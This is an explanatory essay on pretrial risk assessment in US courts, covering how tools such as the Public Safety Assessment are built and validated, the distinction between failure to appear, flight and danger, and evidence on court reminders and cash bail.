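# Court Appearance and Public Safety as Separate Goals in Pretrial Risk Assessment

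## The decision to release or detain before trial, and how risk tools inform it

Pretrial risk assessment estimates, from a newly arrested person's record, how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The estimate, usually a score, informs a judge's decision to release or detain the person. American judges often make this decision within a day or two of the arrest. In *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness*, the legal scholar Gouldin (2016) put the number of people held in US jails before trial at more than 450,000 on any given day.

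Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man for stealing a bicycle. He missed a court date in an earlier case two years ago and has no other charge pending. An officer writes a short sworn account of the arrest, the jail books him, and he comes before a judge or magistrate for a first appearance. Nobody has proved anything against him yet, and the judge or magistrate will not rule on his guilt at this hearing, only on whether to release or detain him before trial.

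Judges make this decision with little information. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of a risk tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge had the officer's affidavit and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job, family and time in the area. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where judges had even less information and made the first decision from an electronic file, without a hearing or any word from the defendant or any lawyer.

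The least restrictive option is release on recognizance, in which the defendant goes home after promising to return to court. With an unsecured bond, the defendant also owes a set sum if he fails to come back. The judge can add conditions, such as regular check-ins, travel limits or electronic monitoring. A secured bond, or money bail, must be paid before release, and the court returns the money at the end of the case if the defendant has kept to the terms. Many defendants cannot raise the full amount and go to a bail bondsman, who usually keeps a fee of 10 to 15 percent, according to *State of the Science of Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Mamalian, 2011). The most restrictive option is preventive detention, which R Street Institute's 50-state survey of bail law, *Navigating Bail Reform in America*, defines as jail before trial with no opportunity to post bail.

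Money bail can amount to detention in practice. If a judge sets bail at $1,000 and the defendant can raise only $50, he stays in jail even though the judge has formally allowed his release.

Two goals can justify restricting a defendant before trial. The appearance goal is to make sure that a released defendant attends court, and the safety goal is to prevent them from harming others before trial. A measure may serve only one of these goals. For example, a text message the day before a hearing can help a forgetful defendant attend, but it seems unlikely to prevent an assault.

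### How safety joined appearance

For most of American history, bail's only official purpose was to get defendants to return to court. The defendant, or others on his behalf, put up money or property that they could recover if he appeared. From 1789 to the 1960s, federal law and the law of most states gave people arrested for noncapital offences a right to bail. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1966 set a presumption in favour of release and listed the defendant's appearance as the only concern for judges to weigh. As Gouldin reads the law, until the 1980s a federal judge could refuse bail only for flight risk, meaning the risk that the defendant would deliberately evade prosecution.

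Studies going back to 1927 found that, in practice, judges used bail to detain people they thought dangerous. They set an amount the defendant could not pay and gave flight as the reason. Bail records from those decades are therefore poor evidence of motive, because neither the amount nor the stated reason shows whether the judge was concerned about flight or danger.

Legislators then began to write the second purpose, public safety, into law. A 1970 statute for the District of Columbia was among the first to let judges detain people before trial on that ground, and 34 states passed similar laws before 1984. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 let judges detain some defendants as dangerous, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Some supporters expected the change to make bail decisions more honest, since judges had already been detaining people as dangerous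 while giving other reasons and could now do so openly.

State laws differ on which risks judges should consider. Imai and colleagues cite Arizona and Iowa, where the law directs judges to consider the risks of both nonappearance and harm to public safety, and New York, where judges are to consider only the risk of nonappearance. A score that combines the two risks therefore fits some states' laws much less well than others'.

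### From point scales to statewide tools

Risk tools are older than the 1984 Act. In 1961 the Vera Institute of Justice launched the Manhattan Bail Project, which looked for people whom judges could safely release without money bail. Its staff used a scale that added or subtracted points for facts about the defendant. Mamalian traces the structure of later instruments to that scale and reports that their designers tried factors such as family and community ties, work, education, drug use, and prior record.

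According to Gouldin, about a tenth of US jurisdictions had adopted a data-based tool by 2015. The number has grown since, though the available counts measure different things. *Pretrial Information Briefing* (Petis, 2026), prepared for Hawaii legislators in January 2026, lists 23 states besides Hawaii as using pretrial risk assessment in their bail laws. The best-known tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is provided to judges in "dozens of jurisdictions", according to Imai and colleagues in June 2026. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that the PSA operates in 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts. An older database, described in Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Landscape*, covers more than 1,000 counties and shows a tool in at least one county in almost every state.

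Counting state statutes probably understates how widely risk tools are used, because counties can adopt one without waiting for the legislature. According to the R Street Institute survey, Wisconsin law gives no direction on risk assessment, but Dane County judges received PSA scores for half the cases in the county's trial of the tool.

### How a risk tool is made

Developers of a risk tool start with records of people whom courts released in the past and what happened to them afterwards. Each person is one row in a table. Most of the columns hold features that a clerk can look up, such as age, prior convictions, pending charges and earlier missed court dates. Another column holds the outcome the tool is meant to predict, which statisticians call the target variable or label.

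Each outcome needs a definition strict enough for a clerk or a computer to apply. In the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues recorded a failure to appear (FTA) when the court issued a bench warrant because the defendant had missed a required date. They recorded new criminal activity (NCA) when police arrested or cited the defendant for an offence that can carry jail time, and new violent criminal activity (NVCA) when the offence was violent.

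Next the builder fits a formula that links the features to the target. A common choice is logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the target occurs, each x is a feature (for example, 1 if the person has a pending charge and 0 if not), and each b is a weight. A computer searches for the weights that bring the predicted probabilities closest to the recorded outcomes. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the factor by which that feature multiplies the odds of the outcome, so a feature with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds.

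Builders usually turn the weights into whole points so that court staff do not have to work with logarithms. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression whose odds ratios the designers rounded to the nearest whole number. They also find that most tools in use rely on classical statistics of this kind and that few use modern machine learning.

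Someone then adds up the defendant's points and converts the total to a scale, which runs from 1 to 6 for the PSA's appearance and new-arrest scores. A local policy matches the scores to release conditions. Advancing Pretrial's *How the PSA Works* explains that each court system must write this policy, called a release conditions matrix, before it starts using the tool. The judge sees the result but does not have to follow it.

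The builder of a risk tool sets its goal by choosing which outcome it predicts, and much depends on that choice. For example, a builder could use the same two features and the same past cases to fit one model that predicts missed court dates and another that predicts new arrests.

| Feature | Odds ratio for a missed court date | Points | Odds ratio for a new arrest | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
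| Earlier missed court date | 2.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Another charge pending | 1.3 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |

The man with the bicycle missed an earlier court date and has no pending charge. The next defendant, a woman, has a pending charge and has never missed court. The first version of the tool gives him 2 points and her 1, and the second version reverses the scores. Their records are the same in both versions, and the scores differ only because the builder chose a different target.

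A builder can also enter a 1 in the column if either event occurred, which produces a combined score. This was the normal practice for a long time. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, a background note on the Utah courts' website, the earlier tools built on data from several jurisdictions all merged the two risks into one raw score, and Gouldin found in 2016 that most tools in use still did so. One of the ten minimum requirements in Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* is that a tool should not combine distinct predictions.

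After the choice of what to predict, goals matter again when someone decides which scores count as high. A 20 percent chance of a missed court date might count as high risk, or the threshold might be 45 percent, and it might be lower for violence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, since data cannot settle how many people a court should jail needlessly to prevent one bad outcome. However, a careful threshold cannot undo the earlier choice of what to predict. If a single score covers both risks, the judge cannot tell from it which risk made it high.

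A risk score estimates what will happen if the court releases the person without intervening. As Imai and colleagues point out, it does not estimate how the same person would respond to bail or supervision, so a high score is not evidence that bail would help. The judge has to assess that separately. Judges also depart from the tool's recommendations quite often. In 46 percent of all the cases in the Utah trial where the judge received the PSA's output, the tool recommended release on recognizance but the judge required cash bail.

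### Measuring how well a score works

Arguments about risk tools often refer to the base rate, the share of a group in which an outcome occurs. In the early Dane County data, 558 of 1,891 first hearings were followed by a missed court date, a base rate of almost 30 percent. New criminal activity followed 523 hearings (about 28 percent), and new violent criminal activity followed 109 (just under 6 percent).

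Accuracy is misleading when base rates are low. A tool that predicted no violence from anyone in Dane County would have been correct about 94 percent of the time but identified none of the 109.

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with what happens. If a tool gives each of 100 people a 20 percent chance of missing court, and about 20 of them miss it, the tool is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is useful but not enough by itself. A tool that assigned every defendant in Dane County the same 30 percent chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help the judge tell one defendant from another.

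The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. Suppose that, of five released defendants, two missed court and had scores of 5 and 3, while three attended and had scores of 4, 2 and 1. The person who missed court has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one person from each group, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because only the order of scores matters, doubling every score would not change the AUC, and a tool can rank people well even if its stated probabilities are badly off.

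Real tools do worse than the toy example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.64, leaving ties aside, the tool puts roughly one pair in three in the wrong order. In two New Mexico districts with good records, Severson and colleagues found a large difference in court appearance between the lowest and highest categories for failure to appear. In the lowest, 90 percent of people came to court, while in the highest, nearly half (48.5 percent) still did.

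All these measures test a tool against the recorded outcome its builder chose, which may be only a proxy, or stand-in, for something nobody can observe directly. Arrest, for example, is a proxy for crime. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 10 of 100 released defendants commit an offence. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 6 of the 10, but in the second they arrest 2. The recorded rates are 6 percent and 2 percent, although defendants offended at the same rate in both. A tool trained on arrests will score people from the first neighbourhood higher if any of its features correlates with where they live, and those higher scores will count as accurate when the tool is tested against arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore place more trust in studies that use failure to appear, which depends less on how many police a city employs. But failure to appear is also an imperfect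 proxy, since a missed court date does not establish that the defendant fled.

The last difficulty is that outcomes exist only for defendants whom judges release, since someone in jail cannot miss court or commit a burglary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss court, and jails the other 40 after noticing something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. The released group's rate of missing court is 20 percent, but no one can determine the rate for all 100 from the records. It would be 32 percent if the judge's instinct was sound and half of the 40 would also have missed court, or 20 percent if the instinct was worthless and the 40 would have missed court as often as the released group.

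The Dane County figures show a milder form of the problem. Of the 1,410 people who received a signature bond, a signed promise with no payment, 439 (31 percent) missed court. Of the 219 who received a large cash bond, 32 (about 15 percent) did. The money at stake may have motivated them to appear. But it is at least as likely that many of them could not pay and spent much of the period in jail, and a formula fitted to these data without accounting for time in custody would rate them as unusually reliable.

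Validation studies mostly deal with this by excluding some defendants. Severson and colleagues left out defendants who stayed in custody throughout their case and those released less than three days before it closed, so their results describe people whom New Mexico judges were already willing to release. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues went further in 2018, in work that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, by using courts that assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges in these courts see similar defendants, so the behavior of the additional people lenient judges release gives some indication of how the people strict judges jail would have behaved. The researchers could not observe outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so they had to simulate those outcomes under a range of assumptions.

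## Court appearance: missed dates, flight and what the records count

A court usually cannot try or sentence someone who is absent, so the appearance goal is to make it reasonably likely that a released defendant will attend every required hearing until the case ends. Kennedy, Blair and Wosje (2022), in *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings*, take "reasonable assurance" to mean a substantial likelihood, and they accept some missed dates as a consequence of releasing people.

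Courts differ on which hearings require attendance. In Washington State, defendants can appear in person, by video or through a lawyer, and must be present themselves only at "necessary" hearings such as arraignment, trial, verdict and sentencing. In Harris County, Texas, a consent decree requires misdemeanor courts to excuse a defendant from a hearing when the defence lawyer asks. The same absence from a routine scheduling hearing could therefore count as a missed appearance in one court but not in another.

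The record of the man arrested for stealing a bicycle includes a court date he missed two years ago. A judge can't tell from that entry whether he forgot, had to work, or was hiding from the police, and should respond very differently depending on the reason.

### Flight, absconding and ordinary absence

In *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), Gouldin divides missed court appearances into three types, a distinction Kennedy and colleagues adopt as a starting point. True flight means leaving the jurisdiction. Local absconding means staying in the area but actively and persistently avoiding court. Low-cost nonappearance covers everyone else who misses court: people who forget, fall ill, cannot get time off or a lift, go to the wrong building, or stay away because they cannot pay a fine.

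True flight differs from local absconding in where the defendant goes. The line between local absconding and low-cost nonappearance is harder to draw, and Gouldin bases it on the defendant's purpose, persistence and the cost of getting the defendant back. Missing court deliberately does not by itself make someone an absconder. A defendant who knowingly skips a hearing to keep his job belongs in the low-cost group because he is not trying to escape the case.

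The taxonomy is meant to help match the response to the problem. A judge might take the passport of someone likely to leave the country, or order electronic monitoring. Neither would help a person who has lost the paper with the court date on it. A phone call could remind that person of the date and would cost much less than jail.

A mother whose babysitter cancels on the morning of her hearing may deliberately stay at home without wishing to evade prosecution. Gouldin's scheme puts her in the low-cost group, as would the definitions that a Michigan task force recommended, under which "abscondence" requires an intent to avoid or delay the case. But a clerk cannot observe intent. Kennedy and colleagues suggest a more practical test, based on whether the defendant tries to resolve the absence within a set period by surrendering or by contacting the court, the defence lawyer or a supervising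 agency. Under this test, the mother has only missed court if she calls the next day, but she has absconded if she is too frightened to call. That seems harsh, and fear is common. In one New York City study that they cite, 65 percent of people with outstanding warrants gave fear of jail as a reason for not surrendering, and 60 percent gave a lack of money for bail or fines.

Suppose immigration officers detain a man a week before his hearing and hold him in another state. A definition of flight based only on leaving the jurisdiction would wrongly include him, so the definition must require that he left voluntarily. The contact test can also misclassify him, since he may have no way to reach the court. Harris County's decree has a better rule, which does not count an unserved warrant as a failure to appear if circumstances beyond the defendant's control kept him away. But this helps him only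 if somebody tells the court where he is.

A local absconder evades prosecution without leaving the area. He might move into his cousin's spare room across town, quit his job and stop answering the phone. He is acting as deliberately as someone who crosses a state line, and flight in the ordinary, broader sense covers both. A text message is unlikely to bring him back. He is also difficult to identify from court data, because although a long absence is a clue, a warrant can stay open for a year just because nobody looked for the person. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports that police in Santa Clara County, California, usually arrest people with open warrants during a later, unrelated encounter such as a traffic stop.

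Finally, a woman arrives an hour late because her bus broke down. She has taken up some of the court's time but shown no sign of evasion. Her judge mostly determines whether her record now shows a failure to appear.

### How courts record a failure to appear

Most court systems define an FTA by the bench warrant, a judge's order to arrest someone who did not come to court. Kennedy and colleagues describe some judges who issue the warrant immediately, some who wait until the end of the session, and some who allow a grace period. Michigan adopted a 48-hour grace period in 2020 for many first-time absences, but it excludes people charged with assaultive or domestic violence offences, and a judge can override it by giving written reasons. Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes* reports that only about a third of jurisdictions allow any grace period, although more than two-thirds, at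 least on paper, let courts consider why the person was absent.

The same behavior by defendants can produce very different failure-to-appear (FTA) rates, depending on how a court counts absences. Suppose a court calls 100 defendants one morning and 20 do not answer. Four of them arrive before the session ends, and six more contact the court within 48 hours. Of the last ten, five return on their own within a month, one is in hospital throughout, and four stay missing. If the judge issues warrants at once, the FTA rate is 20 percent. Waiting until the end of the session lowers it to 16 percent, and a 48-hour grace period lowers it to 10 percent. Harris County counts an absence only if the warrant leads to an arrest or stays open for 30 days without a good excuse, so its rate would be 4 percent, assuming police arrest nobody in the meantime.

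Rates also depend on whether researchers count dates, cases or people. Among clients of the Santa Clara County public defender, between 10 and 15 percent of scheduled court dates end in a bench warrant, but nearly a third of clients received at least one during 2022. The two figures are compatible because most cases involve several hearings. If a defendant has a 12 percent chance of missing each date, and the dates are independent, the chance of missing at least one of three is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32 percent. Slow courts that schedule many hearings will therefore have a larger share of defendants with a missed date, even if their defendants are no more likely to miss each one.

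With those cautions, the latest national estimate is that 17 percent of released felony defendants in large urban counties missed at least one court date in 2009. Prison Policy Initiative's *How many jail stays are due to missed court dates?* reports this figure and compares it with a recent no-show estimate of 18 percent for medical appointments. In North Carolina, ideas42 (2023), a non-profit that applies behavioural science to public services, reports missed court dates in one in six criminal cases. Traffic misdemeanors account for most of the state's missed appearances. Kennedy and colleagues report that about one person in five misses at least one date in those cases, compared with one in ten for other misdemeanors and one in twenty for felonies.

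The highest of these rates comes from New York City, where about 40 percent of people summoned for low-level offences such as drinking in public missed their court date in 2015. The police usually gave them a slip of paper with a court date two or three months away and let them go, so the high rate doesn't show that they were more determined to flee than people accused of felonies.

Builders of risk tools use these records both as the outcome to predict and as a feature for predicting it. On the PSA, one missed pretrial hearing in the past two years adds two points to the appearance score, and two or more add four, out of a possible seven. Connecticut's current tool gives an FTA within two years the same weight as "3 or more prior convictions and an additional set of pending charges", according to the Connecticut Sentencing Commission (2026). The woman on the broken-down bus could therefore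 gain two PSA points in one courtroom and none in the courtroom next door, and neither score would record that her bus had broken down.

### Can a tool trained on missed dates predict flight?

Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that risk tools predict missed court dates, whatever the reason, rather than flight, which it considers the reason bail exists. The tools' makers chose to predict missed dates partly because courts already had the data. Flight is rare, and court records don't count it separately from other missed dates. Most defendants also lack the means to flee. More than a third of people with one arrest in the previous year had annual incomes below $10,000, as did nearly half of those with several arrests.

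In a hypothetical group of 1,000 released defendants, 900 have little money and no ties elsewhere, and 100 are well off and have family abroad.

| Group | Released | Miss any court date | Flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little money, no ties elsewhere | 900 | 162 (18%) | 1 (about 0.1%) |
| Well off, family abroad | 100 | 8 (8%) | 5 (5%) |

A tool trained on missed dates will rate the poorer group as more than twice as risky. That rating will be accurate for missed dates, but the poorer group is less likely to flee. Testing the tool would not reveal the problem, because the test would also use missed dates.

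Real tools may not invert the ranking like this, since some people who habitually miss court are also hiding, but nobody can check without separate labels for flight and other missed dates. The features still give some reason for concern, because the PSA's appearance score uses pending charges, prior convictions and past missed dates, none of which measures a defendant's money or connections elsewhere.

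Labels would not solve everything either. Suppose a tool identified 90 percent of the people who would flee and correctly cleared 90 percent of those who would not, which would be far better than any existing pretrial tool. Among the 1,000 defendants above, it would flag about five of the six who flee and about 99 who do not, so about 95 percent of the people it flagged would not have fled.

To show that flight is rare, writers usually cite the 2009 data, in which 3 percent of released felony defendants missed court and had not returned a year later. Kennedy and colleagues describe this as 3 percent of those who missed court, but the Pretrial Justice Institute gives it as a share of everyone released, which fits the original data. Since 17 percent missed a date, the long-term absentees were roughly a sixth of those who did, a minority but not a negligible one. The 3 percent figure is also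 a poor count of flight, because it includes people the police never looked for and leaves out people who fled but were back in custody within the year.

One reply to the objection is that courts have good reason to care about missed dates even when nobody is fleeing. The Dane County Office of Justice Reform's *Failure to Appear in Court* reports that each missed date costs the court more than $1,400, by conservative estimates. Victims and witnesses may have taken a day off work for a hearing that does not happen, and they may not come to the next one. In Philadelphia, prosecutors and courts are more likely to drop a case when witnesses stay away, according to Penn Today's *Court no-shows*.

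Missed court dates can also put defendants in jail. Vera Institute of Justice's *Millions of People in the U.S. Miss Their Court Date* reports that failure to appear alone accounted for almost a quarter of pretrial jail admissions in Douglas County, Kansas, from 2017 to 2021. Davis Vanguard's *Missed Court Dates Drive Millions of Unnecessary Jail Stays, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Prison Policy Initiative estimate that missed dates lead to about 19 million extra nights in jail a year nationwide. Most of those nights result from the warrant and the arrest, and courts could reduce them by responding differently.

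Other people besides defendants also miss court. Graef, Mayson and colleagues (2024), in *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court*, examined ten years of Philadelphia cases and found that defendants missed at least one hearing in 19 percent of them, while an essential witness or private lawyer did so in 53 percent. The ABA Journal reports from the same research that victims missed court in 47 percent of the cases that involved one. Even if every defendant had attended every hearing, an important person would still have been missing in about half of the city's cases.

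The reply shows that missed dates are worth predicting, but it does much less to justify jail. At $1,400 per missed date, a 20 percent chance of one has an expected cost to the court of $280, which would pay for fewer than three nights in a jail that cost $100 a night. Counting delay and distress to victims would raise the figure, but a judge who detains someone for months because of an appearance score is probably worried about flight, which the score does not measure.

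### What gets people to court

If many people miss court by accident, reminding them should help. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested this in New York City, in the best-known study of the question. The city's old summons form gave the court date near the bottom and mentioned the arrest warrant for missing court only on the back. The researchers helped redesign the form, putting the date and place at the top and the warrant warning in bold on the front.

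Police officers switched to the new forms in 2016 as they used up their old pads or received new ones. Because the forms were not randomized, *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) compared people who received an officer's last old forms with people who received the same officer's first new ones. This regression discontinuity design looks for a sudden jump at a cutoff that should not otherwise matter. Missed dates fell by 6.2 percentage points from a baseline of 47 percent.

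Their text-message study was a randomized trial covering the 23,243 people who had given an officer a phone number, about 11 percent of those eligible. A control group received no messages, and the others received them seven days, three days and one day before court. In the control group, 37.9 percent missed court, and the messages reduced this by 8 percentage points on average. Messages that combined a warning about the warrant with advice on planning the trip reduced it most, by 9.9 points.

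A warning might frighten people who planned to skip court into attending, so not all of the effect is evidence of forgetfulness. The planning messages are more informative because they did not mention consequences, yet they still cut missed dates by 6 percentage points, or about 16 percent. That suggests that, among people who gave a phone number, at least roughly one missed date in six had an ordinary cause such as forgetting or poor planning. The true share could be much higher, since a text cannot fix other ordinary problems, such as a lack of childcare.

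Later trials have been less uniform. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list four besides the New York work (Chivers and Barnes, Lowenkamp and colleagues, Emanuel and Ho, and Owens and Sloan) and add their own from Santa Clara County.

| Trial of text reminders | Defendants | Outcome | Rate without texts | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | Warrant at court date | 22.5% | +1.8 (not significant) |
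| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | FTA at court date | 13% | −2 (not significant) |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 23,243 | FTA at summons hearing | 37.9% | −8 |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | FTA at arraignment | 21% | −8.2 |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | FTA at court date | 50% | −6 (not significant) |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | Warrant at first court date | 12.1% | −2.5 |

"Not significant" means that chance could fairly easily have produced a difference of that size. The texts may still have had an effect, and two of those three trials found differences in the expected direction. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (2025) cites a wider review in which various kinds of reminders raised attendance in 11 of 12 studies.

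The Santa Clara trial is especially useful because it included felony defendants and recorded whether people were jailed. Researchers randomly assigned public defender clients to receive text reminders or none. Over the whole study, 20.7 percent of the control group and 17.6 percent of the reminded group received at least one bench warrant. Judges jailed 6.6 percent of the control group and 5.2 percent of the reminded group on such a warrant, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.2 to 2.6 points. The texts cost about 60 cents per defendant per case, and reminding about 32 clients, for about $20, prevented one from receiving a warrant.

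Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that developers trained many risk tools on court dates from before text reminders, so the tools may overestimate the risk that people who now receive reminders will miss court. If reminders cut missed dates by a fifth, a defendant with a predicted risk of 20 percent has an actual risk of about 16 percent, and a judge who relied on the prediction would be too cautious.

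Video hearings may do more for people with jobs or children. In El Paso, Texas, the rate of missed appearances fell from 13.6 percent in January 2019 to 4.4 percent in April 2021, after courts introduced remote hearings. Kennedy and colleagues report even steeper falls in New Jersey and Michigan. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomized trials because they extend into the pandemic, when courts made many other changes.

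### Does money bail help?

Courts have traditionally tried to discourage nonappearance by putting the defendant's money at risk. This practice has become a political issue again. *A Simple Reminder Can Prevent Missed Court Dates* (Stotler, 2025) describes an August 2025 executive order that threatens federal funding for jurisdictions that have eliminated cash bail.

Comparing people with and without bail is unreliable, as the Dane County figures showed. *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (Ouss and Stevenson, 2023) avoids this problem by studying a policy change in Philadelphia. In February 2018 the new district attorney stopped asking for cash bail for 25 types of low-level offence, which covered nearly two-thirds of the city's cases. Magistrates could still impose it. The share of defendants released on a simple promise to return rose by 11 percentage points, but the share in jail did not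 change. Most of the defendants who benefited would otherwise have gone home after paying a deposit of $500 or less, or after agreeing to supervision or an unsecured bond.

That allowed a fairly clean test of the incentive itself. Ouss and Stevenson used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in missed court dates among eligible defendants with the change among defendants whose charges the policy did not cover. They found no detectable rise in missed dates, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even small increases. In *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?*, Spohn (2023) likewise found that the type of release did not predict failure to appear in four Arizona counties, although the PSA's appearance score did.

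Older studies suggest the opposite. Ouss and Stevenson cite a 2004 study in which Helland and Tabarrok matched felony defendants on their recorded characteristics and found that those backed by a bail bondsman missed court less often than those released on recognizance. Matching cannot rule out differences that the records omit. This finding and the newer one may both be right, because a bondsman who stands to lose a large sum has a reason to search for a missing client, while no one searches for a defendant over a $500 deposit.

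In the low-level cases that fill most courts, small cash bail appears to add little to attendance, and text reminders have better evidence behind them and cost much less. These studies don't show whether large sums deter flight, because they all count missed dates. If only a handful of defendants in a thousand flee, even doubling that number would barely change the total.

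## Danger to the community: arrest, crime and violence

A man arrested for stealing a bicycle could come to every hearing and still steal another bicycle before his trial. He would meet the appearance goal but not the safety goal, which is to prevent released defendants from harming others while their cases are open. Judges often call the risk of such harm "danger", a word that can cover anything from shoplifting to murder.

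In its broadest sense, danger is the risk of any new offence. Narrower definitions count only serious offences, only violence, or only harm to a particular person. In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Mayson counted nineteen state constitutional provisions that allow preventive detention. Six require a risk of violence or physical harm, ten refer to danger or safety without explaining either, and three do not specify how serious the harm must be. On her reading, the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets judges restrict defendants to protect the community from crime of any kind. In *Taming Dangerousness* (2023), Baughman complains that courts have never worked out an adequate standard for weighing danger against liberty, so judges apply the idea of danger inconsistently.

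The definition determines who counts as dangerous. Here are three defendants, with invented chances that each will do a given kind of harm before trial:

| Defendant | Any offence | Serious offence | Violence | Harm to a named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat shoplifter | 60% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| Drug seller | 40% | 35% | 3% | under 1% |
| Man accused of threatening a former partner | 20% | 14% | 12% | 10% |

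The shoplifter ranks as the most dangerous of the three if danger includes any offence, but last if it includes only violence. His thefts cost shopkeepers money, but jailing him for months to prevent the theft of a few hundred dollars' worth of goods would be hard to defend.

It is harder to decide whether a drug seller is a danger to the community. His customers buy willingly and he isn't expected to assault anyone, but the drugs he sells may kill one of them. In 1985 a federal appeals court concluded that Congress had meant to equate drug trafficking with danger to the community. In 2003 another federal appeals court described a man as a danger to society because he could not stay away from drugs. Under a provision that requires a risk of physical harm, a judge would first have to decide whether an overdose counts as that kind of harm.

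The man accused of threatening his former partner looks fairly safe if the judge considers offences in general. The danger he poses is mostly to one woman, and the best evidence of it may be in his messages to her, which a score built from criminal records leaves out. She is probably also the main witness against him, so keeping her safe helps protect the prosecution's case.

### From harm to the record

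Partnership on AI's first requirement for risk tools, published in 2019, is that training data must measure the variable the tool is supposed to predict. For a tool meant to protect public safety, it argues, that variable is whether the defendant will commit an offence that justifies detention. Courts don't record this, so developers mostly use arrests, but several things have to happen before a harm leads to an arrest.

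The harmful act must first be an offence. Some cruel behavior is legal, and some offences, such as possessing a small amount of marijuana where it is illegal, do little or no harm to others.

Next, somebody usually has to report the crime. According to victims in a national survey covering 2006 to 2010, 52 percent of violent crimes and 60 percent of household property crimes were never reported to the police. Reporting also varies by offence. Banks report nearly every robbery, while neither party to a drug sale has much reason to call the police. Officers find drug sales mainly by looking for them, so the record depends heavily on where they look. The record can also include crimes that never happened, because a caller lied or made a mistake.

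Arrest records leave out offenders whom the police cannot identify, and they include some innocent people. They also include many people who are no threat to anyone, since the roughly eleven million arrests a year in the United States are for everything from unpaid traffic fines to murder. Some arrests during the pretrial period may be for offences committed before the defendant's release.

Counting charges instead of arrests excludes some weak arrests, because prosecutors decline to pursue them. But prosecutors also drop sound cases when a frightened witness withdraws. Charges can also be minor. The developers of Colorado's pretrial tool counted any new filing, including traffic and municipal cases, and 42 percent of the people in its highest risk group had one.

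Convictions rest on stronger evidence than arrests, but about a third of arrests end in dismissal or acquittal, and some of those defendants will have committed the offence. A conviction may also come long after the period the tool is supposed to cover. The bail decision itself affects whether a defendant is convicted. In Harris County, Texas, Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson estimated that about 17 percent of the jailed misdemeanor defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if the court had released them.

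Together, these losses are large. Suppose released defendants commit 100 violent offences. At the survey's rate, victims or others report 48 of them. If the police make an arrest in half of those cases and two-thirds of those arrests lead to convictions, the record will contain 24 arrests and 16 convictions.

Mayson concludes that rearrest for a serious violent crime is the best available measure, because conviction is too narrow and "any arrest" is too broad. She also cites research by Baradaran and McIntyre showing that the defendants most likely to be rearrested for any crime are not those most likely to be rearrested for a violent one. A tool trained on any arrest because such data are plentiful will therefore tend to flag a shoplifter but miss a man who threatened his former partner.

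The choice of offence also affects how much the tool's predictions reflect police behavior. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for marijuana possession, although the two groups use marijuana at similar rates. Arrests for bank robbery are much less open to this kind of disparity. Since minor offences make up a large share of all arrests, differences in policing affect a target of "any arrest" more than a target of serious violence. Past arrests are often features in the formula as well, so the same difference in policing can raise both a person's score and his chance of being arrested again.

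Partnership on AI suggests correcting arrest data with an independent source, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, ten released defendants in each committed an offence, and police arrested six in one and two in the other. If a survey revealed the true totals, a builder could count each arrest in the first neighbourhood as 10/6, or about 1.67 offences, and each arrest in the second as 10/2, or 5. The two rates would then be equal. But the data would still show eight offenders in the second neighbourhood as having committed no offence, and the two who were arrested would represent all ten, even if they were unusual.

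Partnership on AI knew of no tool built with such a correction, and some of its experts doubted that anyone could collect adequate data. The correction would not always be large, because for some crimes in some places, surveys and arrest records give similar results about who offends, according to work by Skeem and Lowenkamp that the report cites.

### Rearrest rates and false alarms

Most released defendants are not rearrested, and very few are rearrested for serious violence. *Key Data and Operational Information FY 2025* (Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia, 2025) covers 19,007 defendants awaiting trial in the community. Police rearrested 12 percent of them during the year, and 78 percent of those rearrested faced only misdemeanor charges. Of all defendants, 0.5 percent were rearrested for a violent or dangerous crime. Even among people originally charged with such a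 crime, the figure was 1.3 percent, or nine people.

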